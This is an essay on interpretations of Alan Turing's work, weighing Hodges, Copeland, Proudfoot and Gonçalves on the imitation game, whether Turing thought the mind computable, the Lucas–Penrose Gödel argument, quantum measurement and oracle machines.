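In his biography of Turing, Hodges called the guessing game with a man and a woman, which Turing used to introduce his test for machine intelligence, "a red herring". He explained in 2001 that the analogy misleads because a man who passes for a woman has not shown that he is one, whereas Turing wanted a machine that passes for an intelligent being to count as intelligent. The 2002 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Turing's loose wording has led some readers to think the machine must imitate a man imitating a woman.

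Gonçalves thinks the analogy had a purpose. In a June 1949 lecture against thinking machines, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a mechanical tortoise might fool people but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Jefferson attributed some of the peculiarities of animal and human behaviour to sex hormones. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing answered by inventing a game in which a player without the relevant hormones has to imitate a woman while a real woman competes. We know Turing read the lecture closely because he quotes it in 1950 and his marked copy survives. But the two passages he marked heavily are about Descartes and what Jefferson demanded of a thinking machine, not the tortoise. The evidence is better for Gonçalves's suggestion that Turing gave up chess for conversation because chess didn't impress his critics. The chemist and philosopher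 Michael Polanyi heard Turing use chess as his example at a seminar in Manchester in October 1949. Polanyi thought a machine could play chess automatically because people can specify the rules of the game.

Hodges also objected in 2001 that, where human consciousness is at stake, there is "something inadequate about a definition of intelligence that depends upon deceit". In an example from the Stanford entry, the computer in one of Turing's imagined conversations gets a sum wrong, as a person might, and Turing does not ask whether it means to deceive or why it would want to. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) blames the test's reputation for trickery on Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA. Turing wanted machines that learned to converse, and in 1951 he said that arranging a machine's education to produce a result fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating".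 This defends Turing well against the charge that he encouraged trickery, but it does not quite answer Hodges's objection, because even a machine that has learned without cheating must pretend to be human to win.

The Stanford entry also criticizes Turing for bypassing consciousness. Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that one could question the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student to test the student's understanding. Hodges considers Jefferson a "second-rank target" and thinks Wittgenstein's views would have been a more serious place to start.

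His remaining criticism in that entry is that the game relies on a shared language and culture, and leaves out animals or extraterrestrials with whom we may be unable to discuss their thoughts. This is less damaging, because Turing needed only the claim that a machine which does well is intelligent, and that can be true even if some intelligent creatures would do badly.

### Is the mind itself a computation?

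Proudfoot accepts that Turing took the brain to be a computing machine, but denies that he thought the same of the mind. She starts from the last section of the 1948 report, where Turing calls intelligence an "emotional concept". Whether we regard something as intelligent, he wrote, depends "as much by our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Someone who has worked out the rules of its behaviour will be less inclined to see it as intelligent. Similarly, he said in 1952 that once one can see cause and effect at work in a brain, one regards the process as "unimaginative donkey-work".

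Proudfoot reads Turing as treating intelligence like colour, on the theory that to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. On this reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. This would explain why Turing measured the interrogator's reaction, when he could simply have set the machine some tasks if he cared only about performance. Proudfoot finds that choice puzzling on the reading she attributes to Hodges, who says in the biography that Turing gave an "operational definition" of thinking based on performance. She concludes that no kind of computation is enough by itself to make something intelligent.

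That conclusion is stronger than her evidence. Turing's remarks are about when people *regard* something as intelligent, and one can accept them while holding that people are sometimes wrong. The formula she attributes to Turing also gives only a sufficient condition. It implies that a computer that impresses the interrogator thinks, but leaves open whether a computer that nobody has met does. Even if she is right, most of the argument that Hodges reconstructs still holds. The brain is still a machine that a computer can imitate, and a computer that does well in the game is still intelligent. Her reading changes why it is fair to judge from outside, because it makes the observer's response part of what intelligence is, whereas Hodges treats that response as the only test available. Cooper, who is also reluctant to call Turing a mechanist about the mind, stresses that in the 1950 paper Turing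 asks what digital computers could do and never whether the mind is a Turing machine.

In his thesis, Gonçalves takes nearly the opposite view to Proudfoot's. He argues that Turing believed in a real mechanism in the human head, one that learns from experience by altering its own structure, and hoped to build a digital replica of it. For Gonçalves, the interrogator's surprise is evidence that the replica works, but it can't be the whole of intelligence, because a researcher who aimed only at surprising people would have no idea what to build. This view is closer to Hodges's, and it better explains the years Turing spent on networks and teaching. It also leaves open how far the mechanism extends. In 1950 Turing compared the search for the "real" mind to stripping an onion of one mechanical skin after another, and he did not claim to know whether there was anything inside the last skin.

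## Gödel's theorem, quantum physics and Roger Penrose

Turing's case for thinking machines requires that a machine could do anything mathematicians do and that the physics of the brain is computable. Penrose denies both claims. The publisher, Weidenfeld & Nicolson, describes the 1997 book as relating Turing's thought to "the more recent ideas of Roger Penrose". From 2000 onwards, Hodges went further and suggested that Turing himself had lasting doubts about both claims.

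### Seeing what a machine cannot prove

Turing himself stated the objection from Gödel's theorem. He wrote in 1948 that a machine which decides mathematical questions and never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give no answer, whereas people seem able to find "methods of ever-increasing power" for such questions. Copeland points out that the American logician Emil Post had much the same thought in 1921. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas turned the objection into an argument that the mind is not a Turing machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that Lucas's argument has met numerous objections. Penrose gave his own version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

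To see how the argument works, suppose machine A answers questions about whether other machines will ever stop, and never answers wrongly. Machine B is built to ask A whether B will ever stop, and then to do the opposite of what A predicts. If A answers yes, B runs for ever, and if A answers no, B stops. Either answer would be wrong, so A cannot give one, and B waits for ever for a reply. Anyone who knows that A makes no mistakes can therefore see that B will never stop, but A cannot report this.

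### The mistakes argument

The example depends on A never being wrong. If A sometimes errs, it may well answer the question about B, and B will then make that answer false. An onlooker can no longer work out in advance what B will do, and so no longer knows a truth that the machine cannot establish.

In his 1947 lecture, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that several theorems show almost exactly that. But he added that these theorems "say nothing about how much intelligence may be displayed" by a machine that is not expected to be infallible. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. In Hodges's reconstruction of the argument, people and computers both use computable procedures to judge what is true. Both will sometimes be wrong, and there is no reason why the computer should do worse.

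An early trace of the argument is Turing's remark in his 1946 ACE report that a machine might show intelligence in chess "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". Hodges cites the 1997 book for this reading of the report in his 2001 encyclopedia entry, so the reading can safely be credited to the book.

The mistakes argument rebuts a supposed proof that people outdo machines, but it does not show that people are machines. Turing gave an even shorter reply in 1950, saying that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. He immediately added that he did not think the objection could be "dismissed quite so lightly".

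### Can a machine correct itself?

Penrose replies that human error is irrelevant because mathematicians can correct it. He is a Platonist, who believes that mathematical truths exist independently of us and that we can come to see them. According to the encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, he gave this reply to the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, who had argued that people believe false things, so their mathematical understanding need not be consistent. The logician Martin Davis took Turing's side in *The Universal Computer* (2000). Hodges admires the book but regrets that it gives the impression that Penrose did not know the mistakes argument. Penrose in fact argues against it at length.

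Being able to correct mistakes does not by itself separate people from machines. A machine could answer "it will run for ever" to every question about whether another machine stops, then watch that machine and change its answer if it does stop. Its final answer would always be right, even about machine B, but it could not tell anyone when an answer was final. So Penrose needs the stronger claim that mathematicians reach some results which they know will never need correcting. He does claim this, and calls such results "unassailable". Turing's defenders can reasonably ask how anyone tells such a result from one in which nobody has yet found a mistake.

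In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose concludes only that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using "a knowably sound algorithm", a procedure that they could know never leads to a falsehood. This leaves open the possibility that the mind is a machine whose soundness nobody can establish, which Gödel accepted. He told Hao Wang that there might be a theorem-proving machine that "in fact is equivalent to mathematical intuition", although nobody could prove that it was. To rule out such a machine, he needed a further premise, Hilbert's conviction that the mind can in principle settle every mathematical question.

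Copeland accuses Penrose of abandoning that premise, because Penrose admits that people may be unable to say of every machine whether it stops. This is a little unfair, since Penrose only needs people to see, for each procedure they know to be sound, one truth that the procedure cannot establish. But his argument then covers only "knowably" sound procedures, so Turing could still hold that the mind follows a procedure that is not knowably sound.

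Hodges is more sympathetic. In his 2000 talk, he addresses the complaint that a theorem so few people can follow has little bearing on ordinary minds. He replies that "all human beings show understanding", and that Gödel's theorem lets one study understanding apart from language, emotion and the outside world.

### An argument that does not stop

Copeland's main objection is that Penrose's argument proves too much. Penrose himself says, in a late chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, that it works against oracle machines "almost without change". The simplest kind of oracle determines whether any given Turing machine will stop. One can then imagine a more powerful oracle that determines whether any given machine equipped with the simpler oracle will stop, and so on. At every level one can build a counterpart of machine B, so if the argument shows that the mind is not a Turing machine, it also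 shows that the mind is not any of these oracle machines. Penrose called this conclusion "rather alarming" and said he would not blame readers who lost faith in his argument at that point.

He suggested that the mind might be "just different", neither a Turing machine nor as powerful as any oracle machine. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, tries to give this a definite meaning. Logicians have known since 1957 of problems that are too hard for every Turing machine but easier than some that the simplest oracle machine can solve. Perhaps the mind's power lies between those of the two machines. But a machine whose oracle answers only such intermediate problems still has a question it cannot answer, so Penrose's argument applies to it too.

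Penrose (2016) has since confirmed the difficulty in *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind*, which describes a "cautious oracle" meant to resemble a mathematician more closely. Any answer it gives is correct, but sometimes it reports that it cannot answer and sometimes it runs for ever. The same kind of argument works against it, and Penrose takes this as a significant constraint on any physical process that might underlie mathematical insight.

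An argument can rule out every candidate theory and still be valid. Lucas, who was not a materialist, was happy to conclude that science would never exhaust the human mind. But Penrose wants a physical theory of the mind, and the argument would seem to apply again to any theory definite enough to specify which questions a brain can settle. Hodges stresses that Penrose's unknown physics has to be "something completely different" from an oracle, but this states the requirement without showing how to meet it.

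### A mind that keeps changing

Copeland thinks Turing could have given another answer, based on the picture of many machines in his wartime letters to Newman. Penrose supposes that the mind is some machine, T, and then produces a truth that T cannot prove but the mind can see. Copeland takes this to show only that the mind has changed from T into another machine, which has its own truth that it cannot prove. In 1950 Turing allowed that a person might outdo any one machine, but thought that another machine might then outdo the person. He had also suggested in 1947 that a machine might alter its own instructions until they had changed "out of all recognition", which would make it a different Turing machine.

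Gödel's doubt about a race of improving machines applies here, since a mechanical plan of improvement would make the whole series equivalent to one machine. But the mistakes argument helps, because that machine would include every mistake made along the way. Nobody could then know it to be sound, so people could not infer that its Gödel sentence is true from its failure to prove it. In a lecture of about 1951, Turing called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's power to hit on a new method.

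In 2000 Hodges suspected that Turing was "never completely sure that he had dealt with the problem". He points to Turing's last paper, a popular article of 1954, in which Turing draws a rather lame moral from Gödel's theorem, that formal systems need interpreting with "common sense". He also says that Turing raised the theorem in his 1951 radio talk, less assertively than in 1950. The script of that talk never mentions Gödel, and Hodges may be thinking of the lecture, which Copeland published with it. In the lecture Turing concedes that where a machine fails to give an answer "a mathematician would be able to", but he keeps the mistakes argument. So there is only slight evidence that Turing had a lasting doubt about Gödel.

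### The physics Turing assumed

Penrose attributes to Turing the view that physical action in general is "always reducible to some kind of Turing-machine action", and calls this Turing's thesis. This is a much stronger claim than the one Turing defended in 1936, which was about what a person can calculate by following rules. Copeland complains that many philosophers mistake the older claim for the newer one, and wrongly suppose that Turing or Church proved that a computer could simulate the brain.

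Turing never stated Penrose's version, but Hodges thinks it a fair account of what Turing assumed in his 1950 paper. Turing estimated the brain's storage capacity there, which Hodges says would be pointless unless he had in mind a simulation of the physical brain. He also discussed how a discrete machine could imitate a continuous nervous system, which he knew was not straightforward. He observed that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, and that discrete-state machines do not behave like this. He answered that a discrete machine making random choices could produce the same effects as the brain, though not the same history. He gave no argument that the laws governing the brain allow even this kind of imitation.

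Measurement in quantum mechanics is an obvious place to look for an exception. The theory describes a system by a wave function, which changes smoothly and predictably until someone makes a measurement. The wave function then jumps to match one of several possible results, and the theory gives only their probabilities. Physicists call this jump reduction, or collapse, and do not agree on when or how it happens. Turing had known of it since 1932, when he read John von Neumann's book on the foundations of quantum mechanics, which he had chosen as a school prize.

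Most physicists treat the result of a measurement as random. That would not help Penrose, because random events give a brain no special access to mathematical truth. He proposes that reduction follows an unknown law whose results no Turing machine can calculate. A law can determine every result without being computable. For example, a particle could flash in its nth second if and only if the nth machine on a list of all Turing machines eventually stops. No program could predict all its flashes.

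In Hodges's account, Penrose reasons that Gödel's theorem shows minds do something uncomputable, and that because minds depend on brains, brains must exploit something uncomputable in physics. The known laws leave room for this in quantum state reduction. The claim about physics therefore depends on the mathematical argument. If the mistakes argument succeeds, reduction is still a mystery, but Penrose's reasoning gives no grounds to expect anything uncomputable in it. Hodges acknowledges that most scientists accept Turing's assumption and that Penrose's views are considered absurd by most of them, "though not by me". He also separates the history from the science, and in 2001 he called it a serious and unanswered question whether physical objects always behave computably.

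### One sentence on the radio

The BBC's Third Programme broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing Archive. He argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, a suitably programmed digital computer does too, because it can imitate that machine. He admitted that this involved "several assumptions which can quite reasonably be challenged". One was that the behaviour of the machine being imitated should be "in principle predictable by calculation". He said nobody knew how to make such a calculation for a brain, and that Arthur Eddington had argued that the indeterminacy principle of quantum mechanics made prediction impossible even in theory.

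In his 1983 biography, Hodges noted the sentence and took it as an echo of Turing's youth. He gave it more weight in 2000, after Copeland had published the script, so this later interpretation should not be attributed to the 1997 book. By 2002 he was calling it the "only" sentence in Turing's work that points towards something physical that Turing machines may not capture. He added that Turing, unusually, does not fall back on imitation randomness here.

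That is true of the sentence but not of the whole talk, because a few minutes later Turing asks how a machine could appear to have free will, and suggests connecting it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He then says that this is "not really even necessary", since it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who does not know how it works. This is close to his position in 1950 and suggests that Eddington's point worried him less than Hodges supposes. Indeterminacy would prevent a computer from predicting what a particular brain will do next, but only a law like the one Penrose proposes would also prevent it from behaving as that brain might have done.

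### The watched pot

Turing returned to quantum mechanics in his last years. In 1953 he told his friend and former student Robin Gandy that he was trying to invent a new version of it, "but it won't really work". Hodges quotes from a letter to Newman in which Gandy described the attempt after Turing's death. Turing complained that quantum physicists always seemed to want infinitely many dimensions, and proposed to manage with about a hundred. He had a slogan, "Description must be non-linear, prediction must be linear", which Gandy did not explain.

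Gandy took more seriously what he called the Turing Paradox. Suppose that a measurement finds a system in a definite state, from which it will drift if left alone. Over a short time the chance that a new measurement finds it in a different state grows with the square of the time. With N measurements a second, the chance of a change at each one is therefore about c/N², where c depends on the system. The chance that the system passes all N measurements unchanged is

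(1 − c/N²)^N ≈ 1 − c/N

When c is 1, this comes to about 90 per cent for ten measurements a second, 99 per cent for a hundred and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. In the limit, as Gandy put it, "continual observation will prevent motion". More frequent measurement would not have this effect if the chance of a change grew in proportion to time.

Gandy and Turing put this paradox to one or two theoretical physicists, who replied that continual observation is not possible. Gandy answered that this was not in the standard textbooks, so the paradox exposed a gap in how the theory was usually presented. Hodges notes that physicists now call the prediction the quantum Zeno effect.

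Hodges links this work to the broadcast. He thinks Turing was probably looking for a theory in which reduction is predictable, which would have closed the gap Eddington had left in the case for a computable brain. Penrose hopes a theory of reduction will show that the brain is not computable. Hodges's suggestion fits what Turing wanted to be true after the war, but the evidence for it is one sentence from 1951 and a later interest in measurement. In the passages Hodges quotes, Gandy says nothing about brains. Turing had loved physics since his schooldays, so he hardly needed a theory of mind as a reason to return to it. Hodges wrote in 2007 that "we cannot tell" and that Turing's ideas might have led in new directions.

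### Could an oracle be a machine?

Copeland looks elsewhere in Turing's work for something beyond the Turing machine. His dispute with Hodges began when Hodges wrote in his biography that Turing had discovered a universal machine able to take over the work of "any machine". Copeland objected that this should read "any Turing machine", because in 1938 Turing had described oracle machines, which can do more.

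Copeland treats an oracle as one more basic component. Turing did not explain how an oracle would work, but neither had he explained in 1936 how a machine would read a symbol or move its tape. The universal machine looked impractical until electronics made it possible, and Turing once said it would have to be as big as the Albert Hall. If some physical process turns out to be uncomputable, engineers might use it to build an oracle, and for all anyone knows the brain already contains one. In the Times Literary Supplement in 1998 Copeland wrote that Turing as Hodges portrays him would regard such research as "a search for the impossible", but that the real Turing would probably think differently.

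Hodges replies that Turing said the oracle "cannot be a machine", and that Copeland omits those words when he quotes the passage. An oracle machine is only partly mechanical, like the choice machines of 1936 that wait for a human operator to decide. When Turing classified machines in 1948, he left oracles out. Copeland finds them in the "random element" that Turing allowed a machine to have, but Turing's example of that was the digits of π, which are computable. Hodges also cites Church, who supervised Turing's 1938 thesis. Church had described computable sequences as those that a machine of finite size, with parts of finite size, could write down, and he gave no hint that any such machine could do more.

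These replies are not equally strong. Hodges says that "machine" in the thesis means Turing machine. If so, Turing's remark means only that no Turing machine can do the oracle's job, which is true by definition and leaves open whether some other physical device could. Church's summary is not fully reliable evidence either. Hodges wanted readers to take it "very seriously" in 2000, but by 2007 he was calling it "curiously inaccurate" because Turing had said nothing about the size of machines. Still, Copeland has the harder case to make, because he has not produced the evidence he needs, some sign that Turing thought of an oracle as something one might build.

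The only design proposed is also a poor one. In Scientific American in 1999, Copeland and Proudfoot suggested that an oracle might work by measuring the electricity in a capacitor with unlimited precision, if the exact amount happened to be an uncomputable number. Hodges replies in *Machines and Oracles* that charge comes in whole units, so counting it gives a whole number, and that measuring a continuous quantity in such an object is "like asking for the exact width of a cloud". The scheme needs unlimited precision because a computable number can come as close as one likes to any uncomputable one. Even if the capacitor held the right number, nobody could confirm it.

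Hodges and Copeland agree more about physics than about Turing. Copeland thinks that whether a Turing machine can simulate the brain is an empirical question, and Hodges accepts that "the physical world should not be assumed computable without investigation". But Hodges thinks the sentence about Eddington is a better place than the oracle to look for a prophecy from Turing of something beyond the Turing machine.
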